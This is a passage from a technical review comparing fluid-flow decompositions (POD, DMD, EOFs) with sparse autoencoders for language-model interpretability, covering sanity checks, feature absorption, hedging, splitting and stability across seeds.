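| Three sensors | Residual test competitive, and best when frequency spacing or damping varied |

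A simulated pair of masses on springs gave similar results. The residual test in these comparisons used the same data for the dictionary and the residuals, so it lacked the full guarantee. The new scores have no such guarantee either. R equals the error in an eigenvalue equation for a matrix fitted to the data, while residual DMD estimates the error for the Koopman operator.

### SAEs trained on random networks

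An SAE can also find convincing features in a network that has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on the Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. In one copy, they replaced each weight matrix with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input. The third was the model before training. As a control, they ran the trained model with a new random input vector for every occurrence of a token.

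A language model wrote explanations of 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated them. It then used each explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens activated the feature. In Pythia-6.9B, the accuracy curves for the trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the control's accuracy was close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar for trained and randomised networks.

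The SAEs trained on randomised networks may have found features for single words. A random network still gives each token a consistent vector, which an SAE can learn as a feature, and the explanation "fires on this word" then scores highly. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread grew in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract, while in the randomised models it was generally lower and did not grow.

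Sparse structure in the input can survive random weights. If the input is x = Dz, where z is sparse, then multiplying by any matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This is the same sparse code with new directions, and an SAE may be able to recover it. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small models that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

However, in earlier work, Bricken and colleagues could distinguish trained from random one-layer transformers by these scores, and Karvonen and colleagues found much more meaningful structure in trained chess models than in random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap between trained and random versions of the smallest Pythia models, and they suggest that board-game concepts may not be sparse in the way words are. They conclude that a high average score is insufficient evidence of learned computation,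 not that SAEs fail on trained models.

### Random and nearly random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised the SAE instead. They trained SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B under three restrictions. A frozen decoder kept its random starting directions. A frozen encoder kept its random weights, so only the thresholds and the decoder could adapt. A "soft-frozen" decoder could move, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

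The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the fully trained ones. They explained 79% of the variance against 85%, and their explanations scored 0.88 against 0.90. They did as well or better on a causal editing test, which changes one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts alone.

This is weaker evidence than it appears, because a soft-frozen direction is far from random. Even with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point, a direction can gain a component of length 0.6 along any perpendicular direction during training. That is large compared with the cosine of about 0.02 that two random directions usually have in 2,304 dimensions. The fully frozen versions show how much the learned directions matter. Freezing the decoder reduced variance explained to 58% and the editing score from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Freezing the encoder reduced them to 60% and 0.63.

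Classification with a single feature was the exception. At one sparsity level, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE at 0.70, and one with a frozen encoder reached 0.65. The test picks the best of 73,728 features for each concept, and Korznikov and colleagues argue that in a set that large, some will correlate with the concept by chance. A high score on this test is therefore poor evidence that the SAE learned the concept.

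They also tested SAEs on artificial data with known features. Each activation was a 100-dimensional sum of about 20 of 3,200 true directions. When all features were equally common, three types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. One of them, BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features per batch rather than per input, found 3 of the 3,200. The ordinary TopK SAE recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, TopK recovered 43% and the other three 7–9%, nearly all of them common features, while variance explained was about 71%.

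Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs in general. The TopK results support that reading, because one training rule can fail on data where another works. The researchers recommend comparing any new type of SAE with the frozen versions, and counting only a substantial improvement over them as evidence of learning.

### From a matching direction to a causal test

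If the true features are known, an obvious check is whether some decoder direction points the same way as a given feature. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) tested whether a matching direction also has the expected causal effect. Bal trained a small network to compress 32 artificial features into 8 dimensions. The network represented 22 of them well and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained SAEs with 128 features on the compressed activations, including a good one with k = 4 and a poor one with k = 13.

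For each of the 22 true features, Bal found the SAE feature with the closest direction, ignoring its sign. In the ablation test, Bal presented the true feature alone, zeroed the matching SAE feature, and compared the drop in the network's output for the true feature with the average change in the other outputs. In the steering test, Bal switched on the SAE feature when the true feature was absent.

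In the first run, the median ratio in the ablation test was 169 for the good SAE and zero for the poor one. In 17 of the poor SAE's 22 pairs, the SAE feature never fired when the true feature was present, so zeroing it changed nothing. The abstract describes these 77% as features that passed the standard matching threshold, a cosine of 0.90, but only one of the 17 did. A repeat with fixed random seeds gives a fairer figure:

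| | Good SAE | Poor SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with a cosine of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Of these, pairs in which the SAE feature never fired | 2 | 3 |

All five failures had the same cause. The small network had stored two true features in opposite directions along one line, and the same SAE feature was the closest match for both. SAE activations cannot be negative, so this SAE feature fired for the true feature it was aligned with and never for the other. In one case, its cosine with the true feature it missed was −0.9997. It could not detect that true feature, but steering with a negative sign raised the right output 310 times as much as the other outputs.

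Bal calls these matches causally inert, but the SAE feature in this case works well for the opposite true feature, where the ablation ratio was 535. The matching rule caused the error, and keeping the sign of the cosine would have avoided it. More generally, the audit shows that the encoder and decoder need separate checks, because the encoder determines when a feature fires and the decoder determines what it adds. A feature intended for monitoring should be tested for when it fires, and one intended for steering should be tested for what it changes.

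Bal also examined a published SAE for GPT-2 using 83 hand-written concepts. Only 7 had a matching feature above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of those 7 features never fired for its concept (14%, with a 95% confidence interval from below 1% to 58%). One SAE feature was the closest match for eight unrelated concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Each concept direction came from only eight positive and eight negative prompts, so poor estimates of the directions may explain some of this overlap.

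### Different faults need different tests

A dead feature almost never fires on any input. Korznikov and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it fired on fewer than one token in a million, which excluded 0.1% of features in their trained SAEs and up to 1% in the frozen ones. TopK training produces dead features because a feature outside the top k receives no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so it may never recover. Developers often add a second loss that trains dead features on the remaining error. Testing for dead features only requires counting activations, but a feature must stay inactive for about three million tokens before we can be 95% confident that it fires less than once in a million. That conclusion holds only for the kind of text tested.

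Other features fire reliably but reflect only the data, such as a feature that detects one word in a randomised network. Neither activation counts nor a good explanation will reveal this fault, so the user needs a randomised network for comparison. Such a feature may still be useful for sorting texts.

A feature can also describe something the trained network represents but have no effect on the output being studied. The features that ranked high only for Tiwari and colleagues' truthfulness probe are close to this case. Only an intervention can detect this fault, but ablating a feature that has a backup elsewhere in the network can show no effect until the user ablates the backup too.

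| Fault | Test | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | Count activations on a large, varied set of texts | Features for rare inputs |
| Reflects only the data | Compare with an SAE trained on a randomised network | Simple features that the trained network also uses |
| Real but causally inert | Ablate and steer on new prompts | Effects on other outputs, and features with backups |

Unusual statistics are not a fault in themselves, as Sun and colleagues showed for features that fire on a large share of tokens.

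### Substitutes for the residual test

SAEs have no exact equivalent of the residual test. A DMD mode comes with a prediction, that its function will be multiplied by λ at the next step, and new snapshots can prove it wrong. An SAE feature makes no prediction about the next layer or the next token. The reconstruction error does not fill the gap, because it belongs to all the active features together, and Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data show that it can be fairly low when nearly every direction is wrong. (Modes from a Koopman model fitted across layers, as in Dhor and Chen's work, do have an eigenvalue equation, so a residual test should be possible for them. This is an inference from the mathematics.)

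Null models are one substitute. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. compare average scores, which can discredit a score but cannot identify individual false features. A user could go further and train the same SAE on a randomised network, then keep only the features that score above nearly all of those from the randomised network. The cutoff would have to be strict, because one that 5% of random features pass would let through 3,200 in a dictionary of 64,000. Even then, passing would show only that the score is hard to reach under that form of randomness. A feature could pass a comparison with a random network and fail one with a random dictionary, or the reverse, because the first tests whether training the language model mattered and the second tests whether training the SAE's directions mattered.

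The other substitute is to intervene on the feature in prompts that were not used to choose or explain it. The user predicts which output will change and in which direction, makes the edit, and then repeats it with random directions of the same size. Success supports a claim about that edit on that kind of prompt, but it does not establish that the feature is the right unit, because a mixture of two useful directions can also pass the test.

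Neither substitute bounds the error. Residual DMD can bound the error of an eigenvalue because the flow and the chosen space of functions define the Koopman operator, whatever dictionary the user picks. Researchers have no comparable definition of a language model's true features, so except on artificial data they cannot measure how far an SAE feature is from a true one.

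## Recognising mixed, split and absorbed components

A mode or feature can describe something real and still combine two processes or capture only part of one. Noise can cause this, but so can the rule used to fit the components, even when the data are perfect.

### Why POD mixes processes

Mendez describes POD as maximising energy under an orthogonality constraint. Neither condition requires a mode to correspond to a single physical process.

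Suppose a flow contains two processes with perpendicular patterns p₁ and p₂. Their amplitudes have variances v₁ and v₂ and a covariance of c. The first POD mode then lies at an angle θ from p₁, where

tan 2θ = 2c / (v₁ − v₂)

If the variances are equal, the denominator is zero and the modes turn by 45 degrees for any non-zero c, however small. Each mode then contains equal amounts of both processes. With variances of 1.2 and 1.0 and a covariance of 0.05, tan 2θ is 0.5 and the turn is about 13 degrees, although the correlation is below 0.05. With variances of 4 and 1 and the same covariance, the turn is less than 1 degree. If the variances are equal and c is exactly zero, every rotated pair of modes is equally valid, and the software determines which pair is returned.

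Overlapping patterns cause mixing even if the processes are uncorrelated. Suppose each process has a variance of 1 and the patterns have an inner product of 0.6. POD cannot return both patterns because they are not perpendicular. It returns their sum and difference, with energies 1.6 and 0.4, so two equally strong processes appear as one strong mode and one weak one.

### A test with three known structures

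In *Multi-Scale Proper Orthogonal Decomposition of Complex Fluid Flows*, Mendez, Balabane and Buchlin (2018) built artificial data from three bumps of the same shape in different places. One pulses at a frequency of 15 for part of the record, another at 7 with varying strength, and the third at 0.1, too slowly to complete a cycle. They scaled the bumps to have equal energy.

Three POD modes rebuild these data exactly, but each mode mixes several bumps and frequencies. The singular values are 297, 290 and 284, which correspond to 34.9%, 33.2% and 31.9% of the energy. Because these energies are so close, the original time signals also nearly satisfy the POD equations, so little in those equations favours them over a mixture.

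Multiscale POD adds a constraint on frequency. It starts with the matrix of inner products between all pairs of snapshots, whose eigenvectors are the time signals of the POD modes. It filters this matrix into frequency bands, discards the terms that link different bands, and finds the eigenvectors for each band separately. It then combines the eigenvectors from all bands, orders them by energy, and projects the snapshots onto each one to get its spatial pattern. The time signals stay orthogonal, but the spatial patterns may not be. The method reduces to ordinary POD with a single band and to a Fourier transform with one band per frequency.

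Multiscale POD recovered all three structures with bands divided at 0.4, 10 and 20. Mendez and colleagues call the loss of energy minor, and the singular values support this, since the first POD mode holds 34.9% of the energy and each original structure holds about a third. A Fourier decomposition of the same data needed up to 150 modes to bring the error below 10%.

The same mixing appeared in measurements of an air jet striking a plate. The ninth POD mode combined vortices forming near the nozzle, vortices travelling down the jet, and the flow separating from the plate. When a mode mixes processes like this, the frequency spectrum of its amplitude has content in several distinct ranges. Multiscale POD with four frequency bands separated the processes and otherwise changed the modes very little. But the user has to choose the bands, and narrower bands can change the ranking by favouring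 processes with a narrow range of frequencies. They also represent short events poorly, because a sudden pulse contains many frequencies.

What counts as one process is not always clear. In the wind-tunnel recording of the cylinder, the air slows from about 12 to 8 metres per second and the vortex shedding frequency falls from 459 to 303 Hz. POD describes the shedding throughout with the same two modes. Mendez used multiscale POD to get separate modes for the two frequencies. An engineer worried about resonance at 303 Hz would want separate modes, but someone listing the physical mechanisms might reasonably say multiscale POD has split one process in two.

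### Spectral POD for steady flows

Towne, Schmidt and Colonius (2017) explain in *Spectral proper orthogonal decomposition and its relationship to dynamic mode decomposition* that POD modes mix frequencies because POD ignores the order of the snapshots. The amplitudes of different modes are uncorrelated at the same instant, but one mode's amplitude may be correlated with another's at a later time, so a mode need not follow any structure as it develops.

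Spectral POD, which goes back to Lumley's original work, is a remedy for flows that are statistically steady, meaning that their averages and correlations do not change over time. It has four steps:

1. Cut the record into blocks, which may overlap.
2. Take the Fourier transform of each block.
3. For each frequency, collect the Fourier coefficients from all the blocks as the columns of a matrix.
4. Apply POD to that matrix.

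The result is a separate energy ranking at every frequency. Each mode oscillates at one frequency and is uncorrelated with all the others at all times. An ordinary POD mode φⱼ generally draws on many of these modes, and its energy is

λⱼ = ∫ Σₖ λₖ(f) |cⱼₖ(f)|² df

where λₖ(f) is the energy of spectral mode k at frequency f, and cⱼₖ(f) is the inner product of φⱼ with that mode. A high POD energy can therefore come from one strong oscillation or from many weak ones.

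Spectral POD must average over blocks of the recording, because otherwise the uncertainty at each frequency is as large as the estimate, however long the record. But shorter blocks distinguish fewer frequencies. The first second of the wind-tunnel recording, before the air slows, has 3,000 snapshots. Ten blocks of 300 would give a resolution of 10 Hz and at most ten modes per frequency. The full recording is unsuitable for spectral POD because the flow's frequency changes. Multiscale POD does not require a steady flow. Spectral POD can still mix two processes that share a frequency and have similar energies, since it applies ordinary POD at each frequency.

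### One travelling structure in two modes

POD also has the opposite fault of using two modes for one structure. A wave travelling downstream can be written as

cos(kx − ωt) = cos(kx) cos(ωt) + sin(kx) sin(ωt)

A travelling wave can be written as the sum of two fixed patterns, a quarter of a wavelength apart, whose amplitudes rise and fall a quarter of a cycle apart. A real POD mode has a fixed shape, so POD needs two modes to represent the motion. A single complex DMD mode contains both patterns.

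Borra, Flynn and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Phase Based Proper Orthogonal Decomposition (IPhaB POD)*, show such pairs in a simulation of vortices shed from a tilted flat plate at a Reynolds number of 100. They did not subtract the mean, so the first mode is the average flow. Modes 2 and 3 are the same apart from a shift downstream, and modes 4 and 5 represent the next harmonic.

An alternative to ordinary POD treats a whole shedding cycle as one mode. It aligns the recorded cycles by phase and applies POD to complete cycles instead of single snapshots. The first of these modes holds nearly all the energy, and ordinary POD needs seven modes to match it. The method makes the result easier to understand, but the phase-based mode consists of 84 flow fields, one for each phase, so it takes twelve times as much storage as the seven ordinary modes.

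Sharp fronts are harder to decompose with POD than smooth waves. In images of a shock wave moving back and forth over a cone, Borra and colleagues found POD modes that showed the shock in two or three places at once. These fronts cancel and reinforce one another when all the modes are added, but no single image contains them all.

Two modes with nearly equal energies may together describe one travelling wave, or they may mix separate processes. Their amplitudes over time usually distinguish the two cases. In a travelling pair, both amplitudes have the same dominant frequency, and one lags the other by a quarter of a cycle. Mixed modes tend to share several unrelated frequencies.

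### Feature splitting

SAEs can also divide one concept among several components. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature splitting into features for commas, full stops and question marks. The dictionary may then have no feature for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that concept.

A wider dictionary gives the SAE room for specific features that can reconstruct each case more accurately without activating more features. One can detect splitting by training probes limited to one feature, then two, and so on. If one feature identifies the concept poorly but three identify it well, the SAE has probably split it.

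Sparsity pressure can also produce combined features. An SAE may learn a feature for "red triangle" as well as features for "red" and "triangle", because it can then activate one feature instead of two.

### Absorption: a parent and a child

Absorption can happen when one concept implies another. Suppose p is the direction for "US city" (the parent), q is the direction for whatever distinguishes New York (the child), and the two are perpendicular and of unit length. The activation is p for other cities and p + q for New York. Two dictionaries can reconstruct both cases exactly:

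| | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction of feature 1 | p | p |
| Decoder direction of feature 2 | q | (p + q)/√2 |
| Code for another city | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Code for New York | (1, 1) | (0, √2) |
| Active features for New York | 2 | 1 |
| L1 penalty for New York, before multiplying by β | 2 | 1.41 |

The absorbing dictionary uses one fewer active feature with no loss of accuracy, so sparse training favours it. Feature 1 now looks like a detector for US cities but does not fire for New York. Its encoder has learned p − q, whose inner product with p + q is zero, while its decoder direction is still p. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, identify this mismatch between encoder and decoder as characteristic of absorption. They also note that absorption is worse in wider SAEs because they have room for more child features.

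The usual test, which dates from 2024, relies on spelling because the correct answer is known for every word. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies it to GPT-2. The prompts ask for the first letter of a word, and sparse probes identify the main features for each letter, using up to ten. Absorption is partial if other features supply some of the letter's direction when the main ones fall short. It is full if three conditions hold:

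- All the main features have activations below 10⁻⁸.
- The largest other contributor explains at least 40% of the activation's projection onto the letter's direction.
- That contributor has a cosine similarity of at least 0.025.

The third condition excludes little, since random directions in the 768 dimensions of the smallest GPT-2 typically have cosines with a magnitude of about 0.036. Most exclusions come from the 40% requirement. The test also needs a concept with known correct answers, so the paper extends it from letters to families of related concepts.

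Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different outcome, in which a parent and its children collapse into one shared direction. They calculate when this is cheaper than separate child features. Suppose k children are active together, each differing from the shared direction by a perpendicular part of length α, and every active feature costs λ. Coding the children separately costs kλ. Using only the shared direction costs λ for the feature and kα² in squared error. The shared direction is therefore cheaper when

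λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.375 with three. There is no threshold with one active child, because sharing saves nothing. In artificial data, the transition was within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 conditions tested. The formula does not directly give a threshold for TopK SAEs, because it assumes a fixed penalty per active feature, which TopK training does not have.

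### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

A narrow SAE has a different fault, which Chanin and colleagues call hedging. If the dictionary has room for only one of two related concepts, the feature for that concept often includes some of the other, which reduces the average reconstruction error.

The rotation formula for POD predicts how much the parent and child mix. If a single feature uses the same unit vector d for encoding and decoding, with no offset, its squared error is smallest when d is the leading eigenvector of E[xxᵀ], the matrix POD would use without subtracting the mean. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in a fifth of those, the matrix has diagonal entries of 0.25 and 0.05 and off-diagonal entries of 0.05. Then tan 2θ = 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, so d turns 13 degrees from the parent towards the child, the same angle as in the example with two flow processes. Mixing reduces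 the average squared error from 0.050 to 0.038.

At that angle, d contains 0.24 times as much of the child as of the parent. Chanin and colleagues trained a one-feature SAE on data with these probabilities and found a ratio of about a quarter in both the encoder and the decoder. Their SAE also had offsets and separate encoder weights, so the calculation (which is not theirs) is only an approximation. They tried other relationships between the two concepts as well:

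| Relationship | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|
| Independent | The first concept alone |
| Second occurs only with the first | A mixture, even with a stronger L1 penalty |
| Positively correlated | A mixture under a weak penalty, the first concept alone under a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | The first concept minus some of the second, even with a stronger penalty |

An SAE with two features learned the correlated concepts correctly, but when one concept implied the other, a second feature led to absorption.

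In a language model nobody knows the true concepts, so Chanin and colleagues measure hedging by adding features to a trained SAE. If an old feature contained part of a missing concept, it should lose that part once a new feature represents the concept. They add 64 features and continue training, and also train the original SAE for equally long without the additions. Let δᵢ be the difference between the two versions of old decoder direction i. The hedging degree is

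h = average over i of (‖P_new δᵢ‖ − ‖P_rand δᵢ‖)

where P_new projects onto the space spanned by the new decoder directions and P_rand onto the space spanned by 64 random ones. They use only the decoder because absorption mainly changes the encoder of the parent feature.

They applied this to SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features on Gemma-2-2B. Hedging decreased with width but never reached zero, and it was far greater at 4,096 features and below. The layer made little difference. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, which fits the result for positively correlated concepts.

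One experiment added a single feature to an SAE with 8,192 features. The new feature fired on references to CSS style sheets in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", an HTML attribute often used to link style sheets. The example fits the explanation, but it covers only one feature, which the researchers chose to examine.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. The training loss adds up the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries, each consisting of the first m features:

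loss = Σₘ βₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

In the standard version, every weight βₘ is 1. Suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the feature for US cities. For New York, the squared error is 2 if this feature stays off and 1 if it fires. The inner loss therefore penalises absorption, which would keep the feature off for New York.

But the inner dictionaries are very narrow, which causes hedging. In the same example, the feature for US cities includes some of New York's direction because this reduces its average error. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging. Absorption adds a negative amount of the child to the parent's encoder and hedging adds a positive amount, so the researchers tried to balance the two by changing the weights. On artificial data with one parent and three children, an inner weight of 0.25 gave nearly perfect features.

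Chanin and colleagues then trained SAEs with nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048, 8,192 and 32,768 on Gemma-2-2B, with ten random seeds for each setting. The largest dictionary had a weight of 1, and each smaller one had a fixed fraction of the next larger one's weight. A fraction of about 0.75, which gives the smallest dictionary a weight of 0.32, did better than both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on tests of selective effects on one class, feature splitting, and classification with a few features, and still scored well for absorption. Scores for removing false correlations improved with higher fractions instead, which they could not fully explain.

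Balancing reduces the faults but does not remove them. The best weight depends on how often each child feature occurs with its parent, and one dictionary contains many such pairs. Chanin and colleagues show that a single weight cannot always balance them all, and suggest learning a separate weight for each feature.

### Why the remedies do not transfer

POD mixes processes because its modes must be orthogonal and because modes with similar energies have poorly determined directions. SAE directions can overlap, but training for sparsity encourages absorption, and hedging occurs when the SAE is too narrow and its features are correlated. Hedging is the closest to POD mixing, since both come from minimising squared error with too few directions. Absorption has no counterpart in POD because the POD objective does not favour inactive components.

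Multiscale and spectral POD work because different flow processes often have different frequencies. Concepts in text have no obvious equivalent to frequency. For example, "US city" and "New York" are both active at the same token whenever New York appears, and an SAE treats each token separately.

Adding components does not help POD either. An eleventh mode leaves the first ten unchanged, whereas a new SAE feature can remove its concept from the features that hedged. Nor would nesting help, because POD's first r modes are already optimal for every r. Matryoshka training moves SAEs towards this property, which may explain why they start to mix components as POD does. (These comparisons are inferences from the definitions.)

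### How each fault distorts a ranking

| Fault | Ranking by energy or activity | Ranking by effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed POD modes | A mode's energy belongs to no single process | Several modes score highly because of one process |
| Travelling structure in two modes | Each mode has about half the energy, so a weaker fixed pattern can outrank both | The two modes share the effect |
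| Splitting | Each fragment fires less often than the whole concept | The fragments share the effect |
| Absorption | The parent ranks too low and the child too high | The child gets credit for the parent's effect |
| Hedging | The feature's score includes part of another concept | The feature gets credit or blame for that concept |

Absorption can lower a parent feature's attribution score. Suppose 25% of inputs mention a US city, a fifth of these mention New York, and the output rises by 1 whenever the input mentions any US city. With the faithful dictionary, zeroing the "US city" feature lowers the output by 0.25 on average, and zeroing the New York feature has no effect. With the absorbing dictionary, the reductions are 0.20 and 0.05. If child features covered nine tenths of the inputs that mention a US city, the parent's score would fall to 0.025, and it could drop out of the ranking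 even though the concept matters as much as before. In this linear example, the scores of the parent and its children still add up to 0.25, but the user has to know which features belong together before adding them.

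## Testing whether components survive a change of data, seed or dictionary

A single decomposition does not show how much of each component came from the analyst's choices. The analyst can test this by repeating the decomposition with new snapshots, a different region, another random seed or a larger dictionary, and checking which components return. Atmospheric scientists have long faced this problem. Edward Lorenz brought POD to meteorology in 1956, and researchers in the field, who call the modes empirical orthogonal functions (EOFs), still disagree about which ones are real.

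### Sampling error and North's rule

A finite record gives only an estimate of a mode's energy. If the amplitude has a Gaussian distribution with variance λ, the variance computed from N independent snapshots has a standard deviation of about

δλ = λ√(2/N)

In 1982 North and colleagues used this formula in a rule of thumb that a mode is unreliable if the gap between its eigenvalue and the nearest other eigenvalue is no larger than δλ. With λ = 1 and N = 200, δλ is 0.1. A second mode with an energy of 0.95 would therefore make both patterns unreliable, but one with an energy of 0.5 would not. *EOFs and Related Techniques in Atmospheric Science* (Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2007) describes λ ± δλ as a 95% interval, but δλ is one standard deviation, so the interval covers only about 68%.

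The size of δλ does not depend on the neighbouring modes, but the error in the pattern does. Quadrelli, Bretherton and Wallace (2005), in *On Sampling Errors in Empirical Orthogonal Functions*, derive the typical angle by which mode i turns towards mode j:

θ ≈ √(λᵢλⱼ/N) / |λᵢ − λⱼ|

With 200 snapshots, θ is about 6 degrees for energies of 1 and 0.5, and 18 degrees for energies of 1 and 0.8. For energies of 1 and 0.95, the formula gives 79 degrees, far outside the small angles where it holds, so the computed modes could be almost any mixture of the true ones. Quadrelli and colleagues also show that if the error bars of the first two modes just touch, and the other modes are well separated, the computed first mode has an expected correlation of about 0.94 with the true one. Touching error bars mean a gap of about 2δλ, so a gap of one δλ is a bare minimum.

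N is the number of independent snapshots, but consecutive snapshots of a flow are usually similar. When the correlation between neighbouring snapshots is r and decays steadily with the time between them, Quadrelli and colleagues replace N with N(1 − r²)/(1 + r²). For r = 0.99, 10,000 snapshots are equivalent to about 100 independent ones.

They applied the formulas to 168 winter months of northern-hemisphere weather, equivalent to about 150 independent months. The leading mode of sea-level pressure had an error of about 8 degrees from mixing with the second mode. The errors were almost twice as large for the height of the 500-hectopascal surface, in the middle of the lower atmosphere. Reducing them to the size of the pressure mode's error would take about 450 independent months, or more than a century of winters.

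Modes that fail the test can still be useful together. Gille's *Details and Variations on Empirical Orthogonal Functions* advises treating two modes with nearly equal variance as a coupled pair. The plane they span can be well determined even when the directions within it are not. A user who keeps only the first r modes should therefore avoid splitting such a pair.

### Patterns set by the shape of the domain

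A long record reduces sampling error but does not remove the method's constraints. The first EOF tends to have one sign across the whole region. The second has to be orthogonal to the first, so it tends to have two halves of opposite sign, whatever physical process produced the data. In the 1970s, Buell described how a region's size and shape influence its EOFs.

*Empirical Orthogonal Functions* (Monahan, Fyfe and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of points along a line, each related to its neighbour in the same way. The EOFs are sine waves, and the length of the line sets their wavelengths. If correlations extend only a short distance, the first mode is roughly half a wave from end to end, so a 4,000 km line gives a wavelength of about 8,000 km and a 2,000 km section of it gives about 4,000 km. With enough snapshots both results would pass North's test, but comparing them shows that the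 wavelength depends on the choice of region. Dommenget (2007) proposed another check, comparing the EOFs with those of a random field that has no special structure.

The choice of region matters in a long dispute about winter weather. Over the whole northern hemisphere, the leading EOF of pressure links the Arctic, the Atlantic and the Pacific. Over the Atlantic sector alone, it is the North Atlantic Oscillation. Monahan and colleagues present an earlier small model of the problem. Let x and z be independent variables with variance 1, standing for the Atlantic and the Pacific, and let y = −x − z stand for the Arctic. The leading EOF of (x, y, z) is proportional to (1, −2, 1) and accounts for 75% of the variance. It appears to link the two oceans, although x and z are unrelated. If we leave out z, the leading EOF of (x, y) is proportional to (1, −1.62) and accounts for 87% of the variance.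 Both patterns are correct answers to the POD problem, so we cannot tell from EOFs alone whether the real pattern is hemispheric or regional.

### Reading a mode as a physical process

Dommenget and Latif warned in 2002 against giving each EOF a physical meaning, because orthogonal modes cannot match processes with overlapping patterns. Monahan and colleagues extend the warning to systems whose statistics are known exactly. Even for a linear system driven by random noise, EOFs generally match the system's eigenvectors only if the noise has no spatial structure and the eigenvectors are orthogonal, which they are not in flows with shear.

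Modes can survive a change of data without each describing a separate motion. For a planet on an elliptical orbit, measured without noise, the first EOF lies along the long axis of the ellipse and the second along the short axis. Another thousand orbits would give the same two modes, but the planet never moves along either axis alone, and a theory restricted to the long axis could not describe its orbit.

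For example, the leading EOF of sea-surface temperature in the tropical Pacific closely resembles a fully developed El Niño, the periodic warming of that region, but the disturbances that grow into an El Niño look quite different. A forecaster who watched only for the leading EOF would miss the early stages.

### Rotated modes

Atmospheric scientists have rotated EOFs to try to get more local and physically plausible patterns, a technique Richman reviewed in 1986. The user keeps the first m modes as the columns of U and chooses a matrix R to make the columns of UR as simple as possible. The popular varimax criterion maximises the variance of the squared entries in each column, which pushes most entries towards zero and leaves a few large ones. If R is a rotation, the new patterns span the same space and reconstruct the data equally well.

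Rotation gives the user several more choices, including the number of modes to rotate (m), the rotation criterion and the scaling of the modes. Hannachi, Jolliffe and Stephenson tested these on winter sea-level pressure. With m = 3, the North Atlantic Oscillation and a North Pacific pattern were prominent, but smaller patterns gradually replaced them as m grew. When they multiplied each mode by the square root of its variance before rotating, the leading rotated patterns no longer changed with m, but the lower-ranked ones still did. Rotated patterns cannot both be orthogonal and have uncorrelated amplitudes, so their variances cannot simply be added together.

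Varimax favours patterns with few large entries, while an SAE favours codes with few active features. In both cases a preference for simplicity selects one description among many, and the number of components affects which one. (This comparison is an inference from the definitions.)

### The same data with a different seed

POD has no random seed, so the same snapshots give the same modes, except that each mode's sign is arbitrary and modes with equal singular values are not unique. SAE training starts from random weights and its loss has many local minima, so two SAEs trained on the same data can differ.

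In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 features each on the output of one layer's feedforward network in Pythia-160M. Both SAEs saw the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Feature numbers are arbitrary, so they used the Hungarian algorithm to pair each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, maximizing the average cosine similarity. They matched the encoders and decoders separately. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

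Two SAEs trained on Pythia with different random seeds shared only 42% of their features. For SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of an average SAE's features still had no match in any of the other eight.

Features found in more runs tended to have better explanations, but the explanations of some unmatched features also scored well. One such feature fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1, although its cosine similarity with its assigned partner in another run was about 0.10. A single run therefore misses some interpretable features.

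Earlier results had suggested that features were more stable across seeds. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* reported that its training was robust to a change of seed, which also changed the text samples, but it compared only two seeds. According to Paulo and Belrose, earlier work on GPT-2 found more than 90% of features in both runs, using smaller SAEs with ReLU and an L1 penalty. Their own tests fit this result, since overlap was higher for SAEs with fewer features and for those with an L1 penalty. Overlap also fell as they raised k and rose with longer training.

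A shared seed can also exaggerate the agreement between SAEs. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. Similarities between the features of SAEs at neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to their shared initial weights.

### Subspaces that recur when single features do not

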